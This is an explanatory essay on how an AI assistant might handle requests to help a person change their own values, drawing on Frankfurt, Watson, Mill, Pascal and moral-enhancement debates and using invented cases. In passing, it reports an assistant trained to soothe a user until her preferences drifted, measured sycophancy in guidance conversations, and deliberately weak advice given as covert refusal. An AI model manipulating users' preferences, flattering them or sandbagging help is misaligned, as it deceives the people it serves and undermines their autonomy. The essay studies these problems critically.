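# How an aligned AI should respond when someone asks for help changing their own values

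## What is being asked, and the terms needed to discuss it

AI assistants are programs that converse in ordinary language and carry out tasks for people. AI alignment is the field of research concerned with making such systems act on the intentions, interests or values of the people they serve. For most requests, such as writing a letter or booking a flight, what the person already cares about determines which result is a good one. But people also ask for help changing their values, for example to care less about money, become religious, stop minding a bad situation or give up a scruple. The assistant then cannot simply use the person's values to judge which response would be good, because those are the values the person wants to change.

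Suppose a man who prizes wealth asks for help to prize it less. Judged by his current values, success may well leave him worse off, because he would probably earn less. Judged by the values he would hold afterwards, success would be fine, but this is weak evidence that the change is good, since people whose values have shifted tend to approve of the new ones, whatever they are. His request also shows that he wants to want something different. It is hard to decide how much that wish should count against the values he wants to change, because appealing to either his old values or his new ones assumes that those values should decide the matter.

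*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her preferences now conflict, so the assistant can't choose an action just by doing what she prefers. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does, so it soothes her. She ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. A request for help changing one's values contains a conflict similar to the one between Alice's two instructions, but in a single message.

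It is unclear how often people ask an AI for help changing their values, but two studies by Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, offer indirect evidence. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that an AI conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. A classifier assigned each user one main hope, and for 13.7% it was "personal transformation", a category that includes self-understanding and changed behaviour but also therapy, physical health and companionship. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a sample of a million conversations sought advice on what to do in the user's own life, with ethics, spirituality and personal development among the topics. Neither figure counts requests for help changing values, but both suggest that people already have the kind of conversations with assistants in which such requests would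 come up.

### Principal, preference, value, character, target

A principal is someone on whose behalf an assistant acts, and here it means the user who makes the request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, uses the word more broadly for everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including Anthropic and businesses that build on the model. It says Claude should attend to a principal's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, among other things. These mostly favor the same response when the task is to fix some code. A request to change a value is different because the user's immediate desire is for a change that may alter their final goals.

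A preference is a ranking of one option above another, at a particular time and in a particular context. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that psychologists distinguish preferences from desires, which have a single object. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli) treats preferences as mental states that cause choices, so they explain what someone does and don't just summarize it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the concept "thin" because it includes a person's ranking but not the reasons for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The ranking looks the same whether it came from ambition or from pressure by other people.

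A value is a lasting commitment about what matters, from which many preferences derive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, uses the word in much the same way, for "deeper guiding principles" that hold across situations, and contrasts values with shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances. Edelman and colleagues likewise want to distinguish values from tastes, passing fads and addictions. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts what people want into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity (long-term commitments about who one is) and abstract values such as security or benevolence, which people share across cultures. A wish to stop living for one's employer's approval would fall mainly in the identity layer. "Value" in the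 broader sense defined above covers both identity and abstract values.

Character is a person's settled dispositions to feel, notice and act, and it can differ from their values. Someone may sincerely believe that strangers' suffering matters but feel nothing on seeing it. Someone else may wince at it without ever having adopted a principle about it. People who say they want different values are sometimes asking for help changing what they feel.

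An alignment target is whatever developers train or design an AI system to serve. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a moral graph, a record of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. Simpler candidates are the principal's current preferences, or the preferences the principal would have if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target and argue for the norms of the assistant's role. The puzzle is hardest when the target is current preferences, because helping someone change their values then changes the target itself.

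Alignment researchers were slow to take up this problem because their main methods assumed one set of preferences to be found. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score that the behaviour seems to maximise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers had applied to large language models by 2022, fits such a score to people's judgements of outputs and then trains the system to raise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that both methods treat preferences as static. In 2022 Franklin and colleagues called for a "preference science" that would study how AI systems change what people want, and would include people's preferences about their own preferences. Two years later Carroll and colleagues modelled changing preferences formally, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguished what they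 call genuine value change, in which the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looked at people whose moral preferences shifted over time and asked which preferences an AI should follow. Kanwal and Tran now describe alignment as governing how preferences develop. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use simulated populations to show how personal assistants that hold to an outdated picture of their users can keep those users at their old values, a state known as lock-in. In most of this work, the concern is influence that nobody asked for. The person who does ask gets only passing attention, as when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better.

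### Values, behaviour, beliefs and clarification

Many requests that sound like requests for new values are requests for help acting on values the person already has. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, usually ranks health above cigarettes already and wants to act accordingly. Helping her raises no puzzle, because her present values endorse the result. In their account of how assistants can disempower people, Sharma and colleagues don't treat a change in behaviour as a loss in itself. They consider whether the person still sees the facts accurately and acts on her own values.

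Correcting a belief can also change what someone wants without changing any of their values. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of two lottery tickets. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left one has won, and then you strongly prefer the left one. You always wanted a winning ticket, so the new preference derives from an old one plus a fact. They call a change fundamental when it alters preferences that don't derive from other preferences.

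Expected utility, which weights the worth of each outcome by its probability, shows the difference. In another of their examples, a student is deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and failing is worth −10, not applying is worth 0, and the chance of admission is 0.4. Applying then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she applies. If the chance falls to 0.3, the sum becomes 6 − 7 = −1 and she doesn't apply, though she wants a place as much as ever. If the chance stays at 0.4 but the worth of a place falls from 20 to 10, the sum is 4 − 6 = −2, and she doesn't apply because she cares less about going. Someone who sees only that she didn't apply cannot tell which of these happened. An assistant that hears "help me want this less" is in a similar position, and sometimes the person only needs a better estimate of the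 odds.

Clarification is different because it improves how a user's values are stated without changing the values themselves. Edelman and colleagues imagine a user consulting an assistant about health. The assistant establishes that the user means "vitality and joy" and has no great interest in living as long as possible. To an observer, clarification can look like change. According to *Moral Change or Noise?*, some participants' choices were unstable because they were still working out their preferences as they decided. Their later choices would then express a view that had been forming all along.

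One message can be read in all four ways. Suppose a man of fifty on a good salary writes, "Help me care less about money." He may want to change a behaviour, such as checking his savings ten times a day. He may believe he can't afford to retire for years when he already can, in which case a spreadsheet would help him more than work on his values. Or he may care about safety, which money has stood for ever since his father lost a business. He may never have put it that way, but he would recognise the description at once. He is asking to change a value only if he sees his finances accurately, behaves as he means to, and knows what money stands for in his life, but still measures himself and everyone he meets by what they earn and wants to stop.

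A rough way to sort the four is to ask what would satisfy him. If a new habit, a corrected figure or a better description would be enough, his values can stay as they are. The sorting is not stable, though. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preferences affect each other, so a man who stops checking his savings may find a year later that money matters less to him, whether or not he asked for that. He may also not know, when he writes the message, which of the four he means.

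### Deferring, questioning and resisting

An assistant defers when it helps as asked. If the man asks for help caring less about money, a deferring assistant might reply: "Yes. You could set the monthly saving to run by itself and look at the balance once a quarter, and we can plan some weeks around people whose lives you admire for reasons other than pay." A deferring assistant can still give its opinion. In Anthropic's example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix the user wants. This counts as deferring because the help does not depend on how the user answers those concerns. Asking a question only to do the job better, such as "which evenings are free?", also counts as deferring.

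To question a request is to ask about the person's reasons and alternatives before helping. The AI might reply, "I can help with this. Before we start, what has made you want it now? Would you still want it if you found out you already had enough to retire on?" The AI waits for the answers before giving a plan, and the answers could change the plan.

An assistant resists when it declines to help or argues against the change, for example by saying, "I don't think I should help with this. You've told me that two people depend on your income and that you were careless with money before. I'd gladly help with the anxiety, but I think the caring is doing you some good." An assistant also resists if it keeps asking questions and never helps, or if it agrees to help and then deliberately gives weak advice, which is also dishonest.

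Deferring is easy to confuse with agreeing, but an assistant can think a plan is poor, say so, and still defer. If it tells a would-be convert that the plan is wonderful, it is judging the plan. Anthropic's study of personal guidance measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position when challenged and speak frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure suggests that an assistant's warmth about a conversion may not be its considered view. Sharma and colleagues use "defer" in the opposite sense, for users who hand their own judgement over to the assistant. In this report, the assistant is the one that defers.

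### Four invented cases

Four people, all of them invented, ask for changes that differ in ways the arguments will turn on.

A lawyer close to a partnership at a large firm wants to care less about status and more about her family. She already values both, but she wants her family to matter more than status, which now comes first. She doesn't know how much of her desire for status is her own and how much she absorbed from her colleagues, who all seem to share it. Her family would probably welcome the change.

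A man in his twenties feels drawn to a strict religious order and wants to come to value its life of silence and obedience, without property. He has spent three weekends at the house. He now finds the obedience repellent and suspects that this is because he doesn't understand it, and he may be right. Unlike the lawyer, he does not yet have a firm grasp of what he wants to value.

A warehouse worker has a bad job under a bullying supervisor. She has looked for a way out, but she has no savings and there is no other employer within reach. She asks for help to stop minding. If a decent job turned up, she would take it and withdraw the request, so it is hard to say whether she wants a different value or just relief. Her objection to how the supervisor treats her may also be correct.

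A commodities trader makes money on positions that push up the price of grain in poor countries. He has read about the people who go hungry, he sleeps badly, and he wants to lose his sympathy for them. He is asking for a change of character more than of principle, since he wants to stop feeling sympathy without convincing himself that hunger is unimportant. The people with the most to lose if he succeeds are not Claude's principals and have no part in the conversation, but Anthropic directs Claude to weigh the interests of third parties as well as the instructions of the person it is helping.

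## Second-order desires and the case for deferring to the request

The lawyer, the young man drawn to the order, the warehouse worker and the trader all want to change what they want or feel. A natural first answer is to help all four. Each has looked at their own motives and wants some of them to be different, and it is hard to see who has a better right to decide that. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of this idea in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay that Gary Watson included in his anthology *Free Will* (1982).

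### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is for something in the world, such as a drink or a promotion. A second-order desire is about another desire, such as wanting to want the promotion less. Frankfurt uses "will" only for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and a second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to be one's will. Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and might even put it out of his own reach.

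He then describes three addicts who all take the drug every time the craving comes. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, because he has identified with the desire to refrain and withdrawn from the desire for the drug. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires and can reason well about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire becomes his will. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he wished, but he takes the drug of his own free will because it is the will he wants.

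If the unwilling addict asks an assistant for help quitting and the willing addict asks for help keeping his craving strong, both are asking to have the will they want. Frankfurt's account gives no ground for helping one and refusing the other. He acknowledges that people can form second-order volitions on any basis at all, with no serious thought about what is at stake.

Of the four invented cases, the lawyer fits Frankfurt's account best, because she already loves her family and wants that love to prevail. The young man fits less well. Frankfurt says that, in the standard case, someone who wants a desire to be their will must already have that desire, and the young man has no desire to obey. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives a closer example, in which one of its authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them,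 feeling left out of a whole cuisine. The paper distinguishes this wish from guilt. Someone with a guilty pleasure may disapprove of it without wishing to lose it, so a user who only expresses guilt has not yet asked the assistant for help changing.

### The argument for deference

With Frankfurt's idea in hand, the case for helping can run as follows:

1. Competent adults have authority over their own lives, so long as they do not harm others.
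2. A person's character and values are part of that life.
3. A considered second-order desire speaks for the person who has it.
4. An assistant should help its principal with what lies within the principal's authority, when the request speaks for the principal.

So when a competent adult makes a considered request for help changing a value, the assistant should help.

The premise about authority comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill also supplies the premise about character, since he puts thought and feeling first among the things individual liberty covers. The premise about second-order desires comes from Frankfurt, though he does not require them to be "considered". The premise about assistants has no classic source. The closest is guidance such as Anthropic's constitution, with its concern for a principal's autonomy.

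### From leaving people alone to helping them

Mill's principle is that society may compel a mature person, by force or the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He excludes children and, in a passage few would now defend, whole societies he considered "backward". He rests his case on utility rather than on any abstract right of the individual. He thinks the strongest argument is that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill thinks a life is at least as hard to fit to a person as a coat, which has to be made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse.

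It is unclear how far Mill's argument applies to an AI assistant. After months of conversation, an assistant may know more about someone than Mill's "public" ever did. But a single model talks to many people. If it tends to discourage religious vows or encourage ambition, it pushes all of them in the same direction, and Mill feared that sort of pressure towards one pattern of life.

Mill's principle still doesn't establish a duty to help. He says a person's own good is a good reason to remonstrate with him, reason with him, persuade him or entreat him, so an assistant can question a request or argue against it without violating the principle. Declining to help doesn't compel anyone either, because the lawyer can still turn down the partnership and the young man can still join the order. The duty to help therefore has to come from the premise about assistants.

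That premise rests partly on an assistant's purpose, which is to help, and partly on the harm that refusing could do. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* warns that a recommender system, which chooses what people see on a platform, could trap users in preferences they don't want if it refused their wishes to change them. Someone whose friend won't help them become religious can ask another friend. An assistant that manages someone's reading, diary and shopping has more influence over them, and its refusal could come close to being an obstacle. This is enough to make helping the default, though a good enough reason can override it.

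One such reason is already in Mill. He says nobody should be punished merely for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. He also says that "trading is a social act". The trader's sympathy is part of his inner life, and Mill would have little to object to if he wanted to lose it and then retire. But he wants to lose it so that he can keep trading in comfort. Mill draws the line at "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" and asks society to tolerate merely contingent injuries. Which side the trader falls on is arguable. The harm may seem contingent, since he already makes these trades and nobody in the conversation could name the people who go hungry. But if his sympathy has been keeping his positions smaller than they would otherwise be, losing it looks a lot like a policeman getting drunk on duty.

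### Whether character is the person's own to change

Mill's claim that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds covers the young man's wish to change his character to suit a plan. Mill also claims for everyone the liberty of "framing the plan of our life to suit our own character", but this doesn't cover the young man's wish because it takes character as given.

Étienne Brown defends a stronger view in *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical study of how recommendation algorithms affect people's capacity to be themselves. Following Frankfurt, Brown holds that people constitute themselves by deciding which desires to identify with, and that their second-order desires are part of who they really are even when they fail to live up to them. On this view, people who change to fit those desires become more themselves. Brown adds that people need self-knowledge as well as resolve.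 He thinks it would be strange to try to become suited to pursuits you naturally avoid. A man who finds obedience repellent should be told this before he gives up his flat. But it bears on whether his choice is wise, and people have authority over many unwise choices. It doesn't undermine the premise that his second-order desires are part of who he is.

### Watson's objection

The premise that a second-order desire speaks for the person is harder to defend. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked what gives such a desire special standing, since it is only one more desire. Suppose the lawyer wants status, wants to want it less, and on some days also wants to stay as driven as she is. Her wish to change is then one of several conflicting desires, and the fact that it is about another desire is no reason to give it priority. She might not even care which of her second-order desires prevails,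 in which case she is a wanton with respect to them. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question.

Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He argued that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson objects that if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment is what matters, he argues, Frankfurt's answer defeats itself, because a person can commit directly to a course of action without any higher-order desire.

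He proposes to divide motives by their source instead. To value something is to judge it good, and people can desire things they don't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet and see nothing good about doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. Some desires that sound like values fail this test. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it even when they no longer see any reason to stay married.

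An assistant should therefore listen for whether a request expresses a judgement or a passing feeling. "I want to care less about status" may express the lawyer's judgement that evenings with her children are worth more than a partnership, or a few days' guilt after a remark from her mother. The judgement represents her own view in a way the guilt doesn't, and the assistant can often tell them apart by asking what she thinks is worth doing. In Brown's main example, a different lawyer took up law to please her parents, and her wish to be a painter took shape only after a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in that job. So a question can help create the desire it asks about, which gives an assistant reason to be careful how it asks.

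Second-order desires are still needed despite Watson's objection. A popular alternative is to serve what people would want after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues point out that requiring calm and full information is itself a preference about preferences. Someone has to prefer calm judgements to passionate ones, and if the principal doesn't decide that, the designer will. Kanwal and Tran similarly find it unclear which layer of a person's preferences an AI should treat as authoritative. We should therefore narrow the premise to say that a second-order desire represents the person when it expresses their own judgement about what is worth wanting.

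### Where the desire came from

Other people can also instil a judgement in someone. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to like their lives, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He admits that the problem affects his own theory as much as Frankfurt's. Frankfurt is less troubled by it, and says that if someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. That may be right about responsibility, but an assistant has to judge whether the request reflects the person's own values or ones that somebody else instilled in them.

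John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), argues that inspecting someone's present desires can't settle this. A coherent set of desires proves little, because conditioning severe enough could produce an entire coherent life. He looks at how the desire arose. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

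- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended;
- her lack of resistance did not come about under factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Suppose that on his three weekends at the house the young man slept four hours a night and was never alone. He noticed his attraction to the life growing and didn't resist it, so he meets the condition about resistance. But exhaustion inhibits reflection, so he fails the next condition. If the attraction had grown the same way while he was rested and had time alone, he would pass.

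The test can also count against the values a person already has. If the lawyer would have resisted her hunger for status had she noticed herself copying it from colleagues, then that hunger fails the test, and she is asking to lose a value that was never fully her own. An assistant that treats present values as the safe default would overlook this possibility.

Mele notes that the conditions test only past reflection, so a desire that formed well would pass even if the person now clings to it irrationally. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) doubts that considering a desire's history avoids the difficulties facing accounts like Frankfurt's. Philosophers also disagree about whether autonomy limits what a person may want. Christman sets no such limit, so a man can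 autonomously choose a life of obedience. Others hold that nobody living under another's command is autonomous, however freely they entered that life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would reserve autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. That objection is especially strong for an assistant, because refusing the young man on these grounds would present an opinion about monasteries as a finding about his competence.

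An assistant rarely knows how a desire arose, beyond what the person tells it. And as Christman says, no one is self-made, so if a request counted only when the desire behind it was free of outside influence, no request would count. A desire's history is more useful as a source of specific doubts, for example when the desire appeared suddenly, when a new partner or group stands to gain from it, or when the assistant itself may have caused it.

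### Huckleberry Finn and the trader

A person can calmly condemn one of their own feelings, without being pressured or manipulated into it, even though the feeling is right. In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy of thirteen or fourteen, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, finds no excuse and resolves to turn Jim in. Then two slave hunters ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white. He can't bring himself to tell them the truth, so he says "white", and despises himself for his weakness.

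A grown Huck with an AI assistant might well ask it to cure him of the weakness he blames for not turning Jim in. The argument for deference would apply fully, because he would have thought about the request and nobody would be pressuring him. Watson's account wouldn't help Jim either, because the values Huck would state in a cool moment favor the slave owner.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that Huck deserves praise. She calls his case inverse akrasia. Akrasia means acting against one's better judgement, and in the inverse kind the action is right and the judgement wrong. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing how alike he and Jim are, down to their superstitions, and he surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He never reflects on any of this, but by the time the slave hunters arrive he has come to see Jim as a person, and this is largely why he can't betray him. Jim's being a person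 is also what makes betraying him wrong, so Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had read him as merely soft-hearted. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no credit if his reluctance were a reflex, like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, but she thinks it is a response to Jim's being a person.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks both of them misread the book. Huck shows no sympathy for Jim's enslaved wife and children, but some for the man who owns the children. Later he joins Tom Sawyer in a drawn-out game of rescuing Jim from a locked cabin. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies can't reliably check his principles, because his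 principles often shape his sympathies. He also concludes that people need to deliberate consciously to overcome bad moral assumptions.

That is a good reason not to trust feelings as a class. But it doesn't justify the wish to be rid of them, since Huck deliberated on the raft and his reluctance served him better than his deliberation did. Calling the reluctance the "real" Huck doesn't help either. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should give up talk of real selves. An assistant has to ask whether the particular feeling is a response to something true and important.

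The trader's sympathy seems warranted, since his positions do make food more expensive for hungry people. His request is in one way weaker than Huck's would have been, because Huck thought his reluctance was wrong, whereas the trader just wants to sleep. Watson observes that if an unsatisfied desire makes someone suffer, they have a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers or cold showers. They have this reason even if the thing they desire isn't worthwhile. The trader could sleep better by losing his sympathy, or by acting on it and giving up grain trading. An assistant can help him with the insomnia and with moving to another trading desk, and decline to help deaden the sympathy.

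The trader might reply that his trades barely move the price. The assistant should then go through the figures with him, because sympathy can rest on a false belief. The effects of the feeling also matter. A nurse on a children's ward may ask to feel less sympathy so that she can keep working there. Her sympathy is as accurate as the trader's, but dulling it a little would help the children.

### A presumption in favour of helping

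When a competent adult asks for help changing a value, the assistant should presume in favor of helping. If it merely dislikes the new value, it can say so and help anyway. It needs a specific reason to do more than that. If the person seems drunk, manic or very young, the assistant should hold off because they may not be competent to decide. If the wish sounds like the result of passing guilt or pressure from someone else, the assistant should ask about that and help if the answers are good, since the person usually knows more about this than it does. If the change would put others at definite risk, it may refuse. If the feeling the person wants to lose is an accurate response to something that matters, the assistant should say so plainly. When the change affects only the person's own life, the final decision is still theirs, even if they are wrong.

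On the facts given, the AI should help the lawyer straight away. It should also help the young man after asking him about those weekends, although his second-order desire can't settle whether his present revulsion or his later contentment is the better guide to what is good for him. The risk to others and the accuracy of what he feels both count against the trader's request. The warehouse worker's case is harder. She is competent and would harm nobody by minding less, so the presumption favours granting her request. But her anger at the supervisor is accurate, and she might never have wanted to lose it if she could have found another job.

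## Changing by argument, by practice and by other means

A presumption in favour of helping doesn't settle what kind of help to give. The lawyer who wants to care less about status could ask an assistant for arguments, a weekly routine or the name of a good hypnotist. If all three would work equally well, many people would still be uneasy about the hypnotist, even though the lawyer is an adult and chose him herself.

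The methods open to her fall into five rough groups:

- reasons and evidence, such as figures on how partners at her firm spend their weekends;
- examples, such as a long lunch with someone who turned down a partnership and isn't sorry;
- habit and practice, such as leaving at six every Tuesday and keeping her phone in a drawer until the children are asleep;
- changes to her surroundings, such as muting the legal press or joining a team where nobody talks about rankings;
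- means that bypass judgement, such as drugs, hypnosis or images that flash past too quickly for her to notice.

An argument changes her only if it convinces her, while a drug, if it worked, would change her whether or not she was convinced. Practice and surroundings come in between, because she chooses to leave at six but not how a year of doing so will change her.

The grouping is a poor guide on its own, though, because an assistant could slant the evidence even if the young man used his own judgement throughout. For example, it could introduce him to five contented monks and nobody who had left the order.

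### Pascal's advice to the unbeliever

The classic case for practice comes from the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in the *Pensées*, his unfinished notes for a defence of Christianity. Pascal thinks reason can't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other. Suppose there is some chance p that God exists and rewards belief with infinite happiness, and that believing means giving up at most a finite amount c. The expected value of believing is p × ∞ − c, which is infinite however small p is. Pascal imagines a sceptic who accepts this reasoning but says he is made in such a way that he cannot believe.

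Pascal tells the sceptic to stop looking for proofs and copy people who once had the same trouble believing. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. "Even this will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness," he adds, in W. F. Trotter's translation. The French verb, *abêtir*, is blunter and means to make someone stupid, or like an animal. The sceptic says this is what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

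He could lose the ability to tell whether he has made a mistake. Pascal himself says that custom makes people Christians, but also "Turks, heathens, artisans, soldiers". If a year of masses would produce belief whether or not God exists, the belief is no evidence that the year was well spent. The young man has the same problem, because a year of obeying a superior would probably make him mind obedience less even if the house were badly run.

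Other notes make more careful claims. In one, custom is used only "when once the mind has seen where the truth is", to keep a conviction from fading. That use of practice is hard to object to, and it fits the lawyer. If she has already judged that evenings with her children are worth more than a partnership, a routine keeps her to that judgement on days when she doesn't feel it.

In another note Pascal invites the unbeliever to give up his pleasures and "test whether what I say is true". This treats practice as an experiment, which suits the young man better than the wager does. But the experiment is only useful if someone can still judge the result. An assistant that helps him keep a monastic routine at home could ask him to write down now what would count against monastic life. They could also agree on a date for him to review the list, preferably with a friend who has no connection to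 the order.

### Aspiration and proleptic reasons

The young man might object that he wants to see what the monks see in obedience rather than get used to it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she describes an aspirant as someone trying to acquire a new value, whereas a self-cultivator acquires beliefs, habits or skills that serve the values she already has.

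Callard's main example is someone who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music, which currently bores her. She can't be taking it simply because the music is good, since she can't yet hear that it is. She also differs from a classmate who wants the credit and would be happy to pass without hearing any music. She may bribe herself with chocolate to stay awake through a symphony, but she would drop the bribe if it got in the way of listening, and she hopes not to need it by next year. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning anticipatory, and it stands in for the better reason she expects to have later. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes the proleptic reasoner as knowing that her appreciation is defective and feeling the need to improve it.

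Critics suspect that this is really one of two more familiar kinds of change. If the student's existing values give her a reason to take the class, perhaps because she wants to be a cultured person, then she is only cultivating herself. If they don't, the love of music is something that happens to her, like coming to enjoy olives. Callard argues that these can't be the only two options. On her account, the student measures herself against the listener she is trying to become and corrects herself when she falls short. The change is therefore her own work, although she couldn't have fully justified it at the start.

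Reasons-internalists will object to this. They hold that people have reason to do only what they could arrive at by reasoning well from their existing motives, and it is hard to see how anyone could reason their way from boredom to a love of Brahms. *Proleptic Reasons* argues that the familiar kinds of reason can't explain why someone should keep trying to acquire a new value. If the student only wanted to find out whether she liked classical music, for instance, she would have her answer after three dull weeks and could leave.

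*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) distinguishes grasping a value partially from having a proleptic reason, which suggests a subtler objection. The student may already like one slow movement, and that would give her an ordinary reason to hear more, explaining why she enrols without a proleptic reason. Callard can reply that the liking doesn't explain enough, since the student could play the slow movement at home and skip the class. She stays in the class because she thinks she is missing something.

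An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute. On either view, both the student and the young man have reasons they can't fully state. If an assistant refuses to help the young man until he can explain what is good about obedience, it is asking for an explanation he could give only once he no longer needed the help.

He also doesn't have to decide everything at once. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book of the same name, Thomason explains that Callard sees such changes as gradual. People who become parents have usually imagined it, read about it and watched other people's children, and saying "let's go for it" is one step in a longer process. An assistant can help the young man arrange a month at the house without helping him take vows.

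But people can defend any change in values by saying "you don't understand it yet." A cult recruiter could say it to the young man every week for ten years. One check is whether he is learning anything. After a year of classes, the music student should be able to hear things she used to miss, such as a theme returning in a different key, and describe them to a friend who still finds the music dull. If after a year the young man can report only that obedience no longer bothers him, he may just have got used to it.

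The method matters a great deal for an aspirant because it is part of what they want. A student who took a pill that made every symphony delightful still wouldn't appreciate music, because she would enjoy a bad performance as much as a good one.

### Bypassing judgement with consent

Philosophers have argued about such pills in the debate over moral enhancement, the use of drugs and other biomedical means to make people morally better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who favour it, held in an early paper that there would be strong reasons to make safe moral enhancement compulsory if it were ever developed. Harris (2010) replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that goodness is worth little without the freedom to do wrong. This objection has force against compulsory enhancement, but much less against giving the drug to someone who asks for it, since asking is a use of her freedom.

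Harris has two further objections that apply even when the person consents. The first is that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so the obvious remedy is education and reasoning. The second is that a drug would probably be too crude, because the emotions that lead people to do wrong are often ones they need to do right. For example, strong aversion is bad when it is directed at a race but appropriate when it is directed at someone who tortured a friend, and Harris doubts that any drug could suppress only the first kind.

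Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, uses the case of James, a judge who grew up among racists, to defend changing emotions with a drug. James knows that emotional reactions from his childhood still make him harsher towards African-American defendants, and the drug would weaken those reactions. Douglas points out that a treatment doesn't have to correct the belief behind an emotion. Therapists reduce a fear of spiders by gradual exposure, whether or not the patient still thinks spiders are poisonous. Douglas also argues that James would lose no freedom worth having, since the drug would remove something that interferes with his judgement.

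Two more of Douglas's examples involve no drugs. A serial philanderer stays away from bars where he will be tempted, and tells his friends he is doing this so that he'd be embarrassed if they saw him in one. A man who feels too little for the global poor sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice. Neither method makes anyone's thinking more accurate, so both count as "direct" in Douglas's sense. Many of the lawyer's routines and most changes to her surroundings are direct in the same sense. If it were always wrong to change a feeling except by improving someone's beliefs, much ordinary self-control would be wrong.

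*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that consent isn't enough, because a technique that bypasses reasoning leaves even a willing subject a "passive recipient", whereas therapy and education usually take effort. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, deny that enhancement has to bypass reasoning. By enhanced sympathy they mean a greater capacity to feel sympathy in response to reasons, so a drug that clouded someone's view of suffering couldn't enhance their sympathy for it. This is a good defence of a drug for people who know they should care but can't. It doesn't support what the trader wants, which is to respond less to a reason he already sees.

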